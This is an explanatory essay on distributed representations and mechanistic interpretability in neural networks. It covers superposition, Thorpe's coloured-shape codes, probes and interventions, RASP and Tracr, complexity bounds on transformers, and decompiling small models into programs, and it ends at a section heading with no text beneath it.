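# How to think about distributed representations in neural networks: programs, directions, features and circuits

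## What is a distributed representation?

In a distributed representation, a network represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many simple units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many different things. In a local representation, by contrast, each thing has its own unit. Neuroscientists and psychologists argued about the two long before large language models existed. The distinction matters in practice now because a language model's internal state consists of lists of thousands of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own.

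### From a word to a vector and back

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights are adjusted during training and stay the same afterwards, while the neuron's output still depends on the input.

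The outputs of a layer of d neurons form a list of d numbers, called the layer's activation. This list is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains that a single neuron is one axis of this space, corresponding to the vector with a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Every other direction mixes several neurons, and it is an open question which directions, if any, carry meaning.

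A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, turns text into such vectors and uses them to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At this stage, the vector at the position of "is" carries information about the word "is" but none about France.

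The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer usually adds to it twice, first through attention, which moves information between positions. Each of several attention heads computes a query vector at the current position and takes its dot product with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. The head turns these dot products into weights that sum to one and uses them to average another set of vectors, called values. The vector at "is" can pick up information about "France" only through attention.

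The other addition comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Here x is the residual stream vector after some rescaling, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is the nonlinear function. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron, and researchers usually mean these neurons when they talk about the neurons of a transformer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked well, "Paris" gets a high probability. By then, everything the model has computed about the next token must be in the single vector at the last position.

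### One neuron per concept, or many

A well-known caricature of the one-neuron-per-concept idea in neuroscience is the grandmother cell, which fires only when a person sees their grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) traces the term to a joke. A more serious candidate was the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a cell in a human brain that responded to pictures of the actress, but it turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as well.

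The classic case for distributed representations is *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) in the parallel distributed processing group's two volumes on modelling the mind with networks. Much of their argument is about generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local scheme, this changes the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. In a distributed scheme, chimpanzees and gorillas are similar patterns over the same units, so changing the connections of the active units also changes, to a degree, what the gorilla pattern does. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections affect the part of the pattern that all apes share, and liking onions stays associated with the part that distinguishes chimpanzees. This generalisation needs no separate mechanism. The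 drawback is that learning about one item also affects unrelated items that share its units, which causes errors known as interference.

Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed representations can be more efficient. One way to record where a dot lies in a plane is to divide the plane into small zones and give each its own unit, but accuracy then grows only with the square root of the number of units. They instead gave each unit a large circular zone that overlaps many others, so that the combination of active units locates the dot. With n units, zones of radius r and a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1). In a six-dimensional space, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less precise on its own. This method, which they called coarse coding, works only if the dots are sparse. If many are crowded together, every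 unit is on most of the time, and the pattern no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

These arguments were mostly about codes that somebody designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), credits a separate 1986 paper by Hinton with showing that networks can learn distributed representations through training, and that some of their neurons encode recognisable features of the concepts being represented.

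"Distributed" is also a relative term. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define it as a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons, and compare it to calling an object "moving", which is true only relative to something else. Each neuron must still represent something, and the same activity is local with respect to what the neuron represents. For example, if fifty neurons together represent a chimpanzee and one of them represents fur, the code is distributed with respect to chimpanzees but local with respect to fur. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary in a long-running dispute among psychologists, called the pair of terms a poor taxonomy.

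### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised an example that shows how much the words "local" and "distributed" leave out. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, retells it. The example has sixteen possible objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, and neurons that are either on or off. Thorpe gave four codes for the objects, which he named local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed.

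What a network can do with each code depends on how many neurons the code needs, whether it can represent two objects at once, and which sets of objects a neuron in the next layer can detect. That neuron can only compare a weighted sum of the outputs with a threshold, so it can detect a set only if a linear function of the outputs separates that set from the other objects.

| Code | Neurons | Two objects at once | What a later neuron can select |
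|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | Yes, any set of objects | Any set of objects |
| Semi-local | 8 | The colours and shapes, but not their pairing | Any colour, shape or single object; not every set |
| Semi-distributed | 6 are enough | Often not even the colours and shapes | Same as semi-local, if only one object is present |
| Highly distributed | 4 | No | Any single object; few colours, shapes or other sets |

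The local code has one neuron for red circles, another for red squares, and so on. A red circle and a blue square together switch on two neurons, so there is no confusion about which color belongs to which shape. A later neuron can respond to any collection of objects by putting positive weights on the neurons for those objects. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

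The semi-local code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons. A red circle with a blue square now switches on red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square with a blue circle. This is the binding problem, which Hinton and colleagues had illustrated with two dots whose x and y coordinates got mixed up. Even with one object at a time, Olah's black-circle-or-white-triangle neuron has become impossible, for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. Write w for the weight on each property and t for the threshold. The neuron must fire for both wanted objects, so

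w_black + w_circle > t and w_white + w_triangle > t,

which means that the four weights add up to more than 2t. It must stay silent for black triangles and white circles, so w_black + w_triangle and w_white + w_circle are each at most t, and the same four weights add up to at most 2t. No choice of weights satisfies both.

At the other end, the highly distributed code gives each of the sixteen objects its own pattern over four neurons, using all sixteen patterns that four bits allow. This code cannot reliably represent two objects at once. If one object has the pattern 0101 and another 0011, together they produce 0111, which is the pattern of a third object. A later neuron can still select any one object, with a positive weight on each neuron that should be on and a negative weight on each that should be off. But "green" is now a set of four patterns with nothing in common, and Olah notes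 that a linear function generally cannot separate most such sets. Of the 65,536 possible sets of objects, a single threshold neuron can pick out 1,882, about 3 percent, whereas with the local code it can pick out all of them.

Thorpe's semi-distributed code uses separate groups of neurons for colour and shape, as the semi-local code does, but lets the patterns within each group overlap. In Olah's account, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. One workable arrangement has three neurons per group, with green as A and B, red as A and C, blue as B and C, and yellow as all three. A later neuron can detect green by adding A and B and subtracting C, and the other colours can be detected in similar ways. For a single object, this code therefore does everything with six neurons that the semi-local code does with eight. But a green object and a red object shown together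 activate A, B and C, which is also the pattern for yellow.

The number of neurons saved grows quickly with the number of properties. For a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, a local code needs 10,000 neurons, a semi-local code 200, and a highly distributed code 14.

### Composition and superposition

Olah thinks that ordering the four codes from least to most distributed hides two different strategies, composition and superposition. Composition represents a thing by combining independent features, such as a colour and a shape, and is the only strategy the semi-local code uses. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap. The highly distributed code takes superposition to the limit. Its features are the same sixteen coloured shapes as in the local code, rather than separate colours and shapes, but they are represented by only four neurons.

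Composition and superposition have different benefits. With composition, whatever a network has learned about red things applies to a red triangle it wasn't trained on, and a researcher can understand a huge number of combinations by understanding a modest number of parts. Superposition gives a network room for many unrelated items. Writers on distributed representations have often claimed both benefits at once. The 1986 chapter can be read that way, because its example of chimpanzees and onions illustrates something close to composition, while coarse coding is nearer to superposition.

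Olah uses a counting argument to explain why the strategies compete. Every combination of features that the network has to tell apart uses up a pattern of neuron activity that could have stood for something else. With m on-off neurons, there are 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2^n combinations needs its own pattern, so n can't be larger than m. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent around 2^m features.

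Most real cases lie between the extremes, because features are usually sparse. For example, any one passage of text mentions only a few of the things it could mention. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 patterns, which is enough for 20 features that combine freely, or for about a million that never combine. If up to three features can occur together, there are enough patterns for 184 features, and if at most two can, there are enough for 1,447. Olah describes this as storing extra features in the "holes" that unused combinations leave.

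The argument only sets an upper limit. It does not show that a network could learn such a code, or that later layers could read it with simple operations (Olah notes that retrieving items from maximal superposition takes a nonlinearity). The exact count also does not carry over to neurons with continuous outputs. Hinton and colleagues had already pointed out that a single output of unlimited precision could hold an infinite amount of information, so with continuous values the limit comes from noise and from how the network reads the code. Experiments are needed to establish whether trained networks mix the strategies, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration that they do, using very small networks.

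### When a neuron is a natural unit

A local code can also look distributed in a trivial way, just because it has been rotated, a case Olah sets aside in a footnote. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and another to cars, so that a cat gives (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1). If the whole space is rotated by 45 degrees, a cat becomes (0.71, 0.71) and a car becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both things, but the two directions are still at right angles, so they don't overlap.

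A network's architecture determines whether any one choice of axes is special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. If we multiply an activation by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights applied to it by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now holds something different. Where this is possible, as in the residual stream and word embeddings, the coordinates are arbitrary and it makes no sense to ask what an individual one means.

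Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate makes the choice of axes matter. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis. The hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

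The theory doesn't quite fit the residual stream, whose coordinates turn out to be special in trained transformers even though nothing in the architecture requires it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalisation (the rescaling step) and rounding errors as causes. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension, which suggests that the training procedure can also make coordinates special.

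Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features. But showing that the things are unrelated takes care. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) presents a neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that responds strongly to both circles and squares, and takes this as strong evidence of superposition. But a neuron that detected simple closed outlines would also respond to both shapes. The Aniston neuron is ambiguous in a similar way, since a cell for the cast of *Friends* would respond to both actresses.

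The frequency of clean neurons is also less settled than it seemed a few years ago. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match a clean feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. This weakens the case for abandoning neurons as a unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that each neuron is monosemantic, since a behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if each of them also contributes to other behaviours.

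### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers commonly study what an activation contains with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property off activations. They run the model on many labelled sentences, record the activation h at some layer, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the property holds (the subject is plural, say) and negative when it does not. They keep the model's weights fixed throughout. According to Barez and colleagues, work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued many types of information in activations.

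A probe for a feature can succeed even when the code has no such feature in any useful sense. In Olah's local code, a probe for "red" will work perfectly by putting equal weight on the neurons for red circles, red squares and every other red shape. But each of those neurons responds to only one shape, and only the probe's sum responds to red things in general.

The appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an even starker example, a tiny network that adds three numbers i, j and k. It has three hidden neurons, which compute i + j, i + j + k and a copy of k. The output equals the second neuron's value and ignores the other two. Given 3, 4 and 5, the hidden values are 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j without error, but the network doesn't use that value, since replacing the 7 with 700 leaves the output at 12. The probe's success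 therefore doesn't show that the network adds i and j first and then adds k. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains more generally that a probe can reveal a correlation between an activation and a property, but not whether the model uses the property to make its predictions.

Replacing the 7 by 700 is an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run to see what effect the change has. Researchers set part of an activation to zero, add a vector to it, or swap in the value from a run on another input. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the combination of probes and interventions causal probing. A probe finds a property, then the researcher removes or alters it and checks the model's predictions to see whether it mattered.

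In 2021 Elazar and colleagues did this by deletion, in a method called amnesic probing. They trained a probe, removed its direction w from the activation h by projection (h becomes h − (w·h)w, if w has length 1), trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated. Then they looked at what the model could no longer do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the result as no correlation between how well a probe performed and how much the property mattered to the task. But some probes do seem to find something the model uses. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to nudge a language model's activations, and the model got better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

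Interventions can also mislead. A good intervention changes the intended property and as little else as possible, which is hard when features overlap. Deleting a direction may damage other features that share it, and deleting many directions may damage the model in general. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control. If removing ten random directions damages the model as much as removing the ten that carry part of speech, the damage isn't evidence that the model was using part of speech.

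## What does it mean to call a neural network a program or a logical system?

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nervous system as a network of simple logical elements. Each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of inputs that are either 0 or 1, and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs of weight 1 fires only when both are on (AND) if its threshold is 2, and when at least one is on (OR) if its threshold is 1. A single input with weight −1 and a threshold of 0 gives NOT. Networks of such neurons can compute every logical function. For example, no single threshold neuron with the semi-local code as input can pick out black circles and white triangles, but three neurons can. One fires for black AND circle, another fires for white AND triangle, and the third takes the OR of their outputs.

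We can read a network like this as a formula because every neuron is a gate and a person chose every weight. In today's networks, neurons output continuous numbers and training sets the weights, so researchers tend to compare these networks to a compiled program for which nobody has the source code.

### Parameters as a binary file

The best-known comparison of a neural network to a program is in Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, how it computes its output.

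| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| A variable, or its place in memory | A neuron, or a direction in activation space |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

Olah uses the comparison to argue that understanding a large network is possible at all. The obstacle is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length (the curse of dimensionality). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token prompts, so nobody can understand a language model by going through its inputs. Olah doubts that considering only realistic inputs helps much, since even natural photographs vary in a great many ways (any object could enter the picture from any side).

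Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to check one by one, but people often manage to reverse engineer it because its code describes its behaviour without listing every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but a compiled operating system is very large too.

But we can't interpret a weight without knowing what the two activations it connects represent, just as we can't interpret y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse engineering a program has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one means from how the program uses it. Similarly, we have to divide a network's activations, which are long vectors, into parts that a person can understand separately. Olah considers this the central task, more so than finding modules. He thinks a program written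 as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into coherent variables would be terrifying.

It then matters a lot what counts as a variable. The counterpart in a network is the feature, which Olah finds surprisingly hard to define. Defining a feature as a property that people can articulate excludes features that humans don't understand, while defining it as any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures, such as a detector for cars and cats. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, or as the things that would each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Both definitions presuppose that the representation does decompose, which Olah assumes for the sake of argument. He makes a good case about what a reverse engineer needs, but experiments have to determine whether trained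 networks have it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A statement like "this transformer runs a sorting program" can mean at least three things:

- The capacity claim is that a transformer can implement the program, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out.
- The behaviour claim is that a short program gives the same outputs as a particular trained model over some range of inputs.
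- The mechanism claim is that the model's internal steps are the program's steps.

For the tiny network that adds i, j and k, two of these claims about the program "add i and j, then add k" are true and one is false. The behaviour claim is true for every input. The mechanism claim is false, because the network never uses the neuron that holds i + j. The capacity claim is true, because the network would carry out the program if its output summed that neuron and the one that holds k.

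Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related distinction in 1988, when they argued that a network might merely implement a symbolic system. Testing a claim about a network's mechanism requires interventions. Causal abstraction is one way to organise them. It checks whether corresponding changes to a program and a network have corresponding effects.

The word "short" also matters in the behaviour claim, because every network already runs on a computer, and its own code is a program that matches it exactly.

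### Writing programs for a transformer

Researchers had long used finite-state machines as a model of recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. Transformers had no comparable model until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. The `select` operation marks which positions each position draws from, and `aggregate` then averages the values found there. Together they move information between positions, as an attention head does.

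A program that counts how often each letter of a word occurs takes two lines:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok)
```

On the word "hello", the first line compares every letter with every other and marks the matches:

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
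| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second line counts the marks in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

A transformer does the comparison by taking dot products between queries and keys. If each letter has its own direction at right angles to the others, the dot product is large when two letters match and zero when they don't. With large enough weights, the softmax then puts nearly all the attention on the matches.

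Counting them is harder, because attention weights always sum to one. Each "l" gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the two "l"s, and an average of ones is 1 however many matches there are. The solution is to put a start marker in front of the word and have every position attend to it along with the matches. The value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, so a letter that occurs c times receives 1/(c + 1). For "hello", that is 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2. The MLP then computes 1/x − 1 at each position and recovers 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. All of this fits into one layer with one attention head. (RASP describes transformers that look in both directions. In a model that sees only earlier tokens, the first "l" would get a count of 1.)

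We can also use a RASP program to work out how large a transformer is sufficient to run it, since every aggregation needs a head in a later layer than its inputs. RASP doesn't allow loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language.

They trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. On seven of them, the best model got more than 99.5 percent of its test answers right. When they removed one of the two layers that the program for reversing a string needs, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent. But removing a layer for sorting only lowered accuracy from 99.8 to 99.0 percent. The smaller model had apparently found another method, counting how often each token appears, which works because the alphabet is limited.

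High accuracy supports the behaviour claim here, at least on the kind of inputs tested. The evidence for the mechanism claim is much weaker. When Weiss and colleagues compared the trained models' attention patterns with those of their programs, they recorded a full match for only one task, counting letters with a start marker. On three harder tasks, they trained models both to imitate the programs' attention patterns and to give the right answers, and the models learned to do both. So transformers can learn these programs when trained to imitate their attention patterns, but ordinary training often produces a different mechanism.

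Weiss and colleagues compiled their programs only as far as a plan of layers and heads. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, *Tracr* (2023), produces weights for a subset of RASP. The appendices to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describe how it works. Given a vocabulary and a maximum length, the compiler works out every value that each variable could take. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. Elementwise operations become MLPs that act as lookup tables, or as piecewise linear approximations for numbers, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. The longest chain of dependent steps determines the number of layers.

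For a compiled model, all three claims are true by construction, so the right answer is known and the model is useful for testing interpretability methods. The test is fairly easy, however, because compiled models have no superposition unless somebody adds it, and they use only hard attention, which ignores unselected positions. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they also often have more layers than they need, and their weights resemble those of trained models only after a further translation step.

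Smolensky and colleagues compile a language other than RASP into variants of the transformer. Its programs consist of rules, each with a condition and an action, and one rule can check several properties of a token at once. Being able to write transformer programs in one style is therefore poor evidence that trained transformers compute in that style.

### What logic and circuit theory rule out

Formal results about transformers mostly concern the capacity claim. A typical theorem establishes whether any transformer of a fixed size can recognise exactly the strings in a given set, such as all strings with balanced brackets, at every length.

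The answers often refer to two circuit classes. AC⁰ contains what circuits of fixed depth and moderate (polynomial) size can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether most of their inputs are on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that both classes have exact counterparts in logic. AC⁰ corresponds to first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", with an added operation for reading the binary digits of a number. TC⁰ corresponds to the same logic with a quantifier for "most". If a kind of transformer falls inside one of these classes, a formula in the matching logic describes whatever such a transformer recognises.

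| Assumptions about the transformer | What it can recognise lies within |
|---|---|
| Constant precision, with every arithmetic operation rounded | AC⁰ |
| Fixed precision, attention in both directions, position encodings made of sine waves with rational frequencies | FOC[+; MOD], a logic with counting, addition and remainders that is strictly weaker than TC⁰ |
| Fixed precision, softmax attention to current and earlier positions only, no position encodings | C-RASP, a counting logic |
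| Softmax attention, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the input length | TC⁰ |

The first three rows come from results collected in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026). Theorists suspect, but have not proved, that TC⁰ contains sets of strings that no softmax transformer can recognise.

Changing an assumption can change the answer a lot. C-RASP formulas count the earlier positions at which some condition holds and compare the counts, so they can express that a string has as many a's as b's. C-RASP has no way to refer to the immediately preceding position, so its formulas can't express that a string contains two a's in a row, an example from *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026). Therefore, no transformer of the kind in the third row can detect "aa" in strings of every length. But this limit doesn't carry over to a language model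 with position encodings and a maximum input length.

The bounds also apply to a single pass through the network. A model that uses chain of thought makes many passes, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Even so, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) cites a proof that chains of thought in C-RASP are not Turing-complete, so they can't carry out some computations.

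Every fixed-precision transformer in the third row has a logical program that matches its behaviour exactly, but the program can be enormous. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a translation into C-RASP₊, a restricted form of C-RASP. For a model with d dimensions and p-bit numbers, one step of the translation can add on the order of p²d² · 2^(p²d) to the program's size. With 2-bit numbers and 16 dimensions, the exponential factor alone is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. This is an upper limit from a general-purpose construction, and a particular model may have a much shorter program.

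The length of the shortest description also depends on the logic. C-RASP₊ can describe the same sets of strings as a version of linear temporal logic, which expresses what was true earlier in a sequence. But *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that C-RASP₊ descriptions can be exponentially shorter, and suggests that C-RASP₊ may therefore be a closer model of transformers.

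### Recovering a program from a trained model

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) went in the opposite direction from Tracr. They trained small transformers in the ordinary way, then tried to extract short programs from the weights.

Their method first rewrites the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. This rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, but it produces exponentially long programs. The method then uses interventions to remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output, and where possible replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the matching token". Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if, on at least 90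 percent of inputs, the program made the same prediction as the model at every position the model was trained to predict.

A model with four layers of four heads each, built to find the most frequent character in a string, was converted into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which average the tokens seen so far, use the averages as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. For "hello", the averages are 0.2 for h, e and o and 0.4 for l, so the program predicts l. A one-layer model for the same task gave a 56-line program, which was reduced to an equivalent three-line program.

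Whether a program could be extracted depended on whether the model generalised to longer strings. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs shorter than about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least some models passed this test on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could extract short programs from the models that passed but not from those that failed. The results were less consistent for formal languages such as nested brackets. Models generalised on 14 of 17 languages, but extraction succeeded on only nine of those 14 and on none of the other three.

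This is better evidence for the mechanism claim than a program guessed and then fitted to the outputs, because the extracted program comes from the model's own weights, and its lines correspond to attention heads and MLPs that the model needs. But a program can count as successful while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten, and the method also refits some of the MLPs. For copying strings in which each pair of neighbouring tokens is unique, Huang and colleagues found two quite different programs in different models, so knowing the task isn't enough to know the program.

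It is unclear whether this extends to large language models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but they consider it plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and Huang and colleagues' program for copying a string without repeated tokens works the same way.

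### Does training search for programs?

Some researchers hold the much broader hypothesis that deep learning works because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. This view is fairly common among interpretability researchers and at the leading AI companies, though not in machine learning as a whole. If it is true, the mechanism claim holds for most successful networks, including those that nobody can yet interpret.

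Advocates define a program as a solution made of simple pieces, each of which acts on only a few inputs. They take this from what standard models of computation have in common. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time. The limit on inputs matters because a piece that took every input could be a lookup table for the whole task. The values may be continuous, but the pieces must be distinct. The definition is meant for structure that training adds, since the architecture already consists of small operations whatever the network learns. A neuron in a large transformer takes thousands of inputs, so the definition fits only if a few features largely determine the result of each step.

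The direct evidence comes from cases where researchers have found such structure. For example, a small transformer uses a trigonometric method to do modular addition. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars takes its input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many detectors for different objects share the same edge detectors.

Advocates also cite how networks generalise as evidence. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier once with correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted both training sets almost perfectly, but generalised only when the labels were correct. The network's capacity can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. The hypothesis's explanation is that training tends to find simple programs, and no simple program fits random labels. But other biases would explain the result as well.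 One example is a bias towards smooth functions, since similar images tend to share a correct label but not a random one.

The hypothesis has a serious theoretical problem, which its advocates acknowledge. Programs are discrete, so replacing one addition with a subtraction gives a different program, but a network's weights are continuous. If we gradually change the weights from a setting that implements program A to one that implements program B, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which A stops and B begins. Identifying a program with the function it computes doesn't solve this, because a lookup table and a real method for modular addition can compute the same function.

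The hypothesis requires a mathematical account of a space of programs inside the space of weights, and no such account exists yet. As a clue, advocates point out that some choices of weights make a network effectively smaller. For instance, if a neuron never fires, the network behaves as if that neuron weren't there, which gives training a way to add or remove parts.

The search itself is also unexplained. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described the theoretical ideal, which is to consider every program consistent with the data and give shorter ones more weight. Nobody can compute this exactly, and even approximations take exponential time. If gradient descent achieves something similar in a reasonable amount of time, researchers don't know how.

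Advocates call this process "program synthesis", and a critic trained in that field objected to the name. Program synthesis is an established field whose researchers search restricted sets of programs with tools such as logic solvers. The advocates had contrasted their idea with brute-force search and with methods that build in assumptions about the problem. But brute-force search is a textbook synthesis technique, and the critic doubted that any work in the field avoids such assumptions.

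Once the critic read the term as "Solomonoff induction" instead, the hypothesis seemed almost too obvious to state, because the critic couldn't see what else networks would do besides reuse parts and compute intermediate results. The critic expected networks to resemble biological systems or programs produced by simulated evolution, which are modular in many ways but full of odd dependencies. They would find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. This seems to be the most useful objection, because it raises the question of how simple and separable the pieces must be for the hypothesis to mean more than that networks have some internal structure.

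### When the insides look messy

Most trained networks don't look like programs when researchers examine their internals, and clean, complete explanations of them are rare. Advocates of the program view reply that researchers may be using tools suited to the wrong level of analysis. They often cite Jonas and Kording (2017), *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor running video games. People understand this chip at every level, so the results could be checked against how it actually works. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information. For example, disabling one transistor may stop a particular game from running, but that doesn't mean the transistor is specific to that game, since it may take part in many unrelated operations, much like a polysemantic neuron.

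The microprocessor example shows that messiness doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't support the hypothesis either. We know that a microprocessor runs programs because engineers designed it to, and the same methods would also fail on a system with no program in it. The decompilation experiments are more informative because Huang and colleagues applied one method to many small transformers of similar size. They found short programs in most of the models that generalised to longer inputs and in almost none of those that didn't. This doesn't prove that the other models contain no program, but it suggests that some of the messiness comes from the networks and not only from the tools.

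### Most programs have no short algorithm

We also have a mathematical reason not to expect a readable algorithm by default. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges carry operations on abstract data, such as "take the remainder". A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each edge with a smaller program that carries out that edge's operation.

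Under this definition, one program can implement several algorithms. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly takes remainders, and another finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true, because a program can compute remainders in other ways. So two different claims about a neural network's mechanism can both be correct, with one more detailed than the other.

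Under this definition, the complete list of a network's matrices also counts as an algorithm. Seiller considers such an algorithm uninformative and adds a condition. A program P has a succinct algorithm A if size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f is a function, such as the square root, that grows more slowly than its input. He states that the share of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows.

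A counting argument shows that very few programs have a much shorter description. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, but fewer than 2^51 descriptions of 50 bits or less. If each description yields one program, fewer than one program in 500 trillion has a description half its length. The argument requires a fixed procedure for turning descriptions into programs, because otherwise a single edge labelled "do the whole task" would count as a succinct algorithm for any task.

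Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect networks with generic parameters to have succinct algorithms. But trained parameters aren't generic, because training selects them, and the model whose 16 million lines shrank to three is evidently one of the rare networks that have a succinct algorithm. The hypothesis that training searches for programs is in effect a claim that training regularly finds such networks. The counting argument doesn't refute this claim, but the claim needs evidence for each type of network, since large programs don't usually have short algorithms.

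### How much the labels contribute

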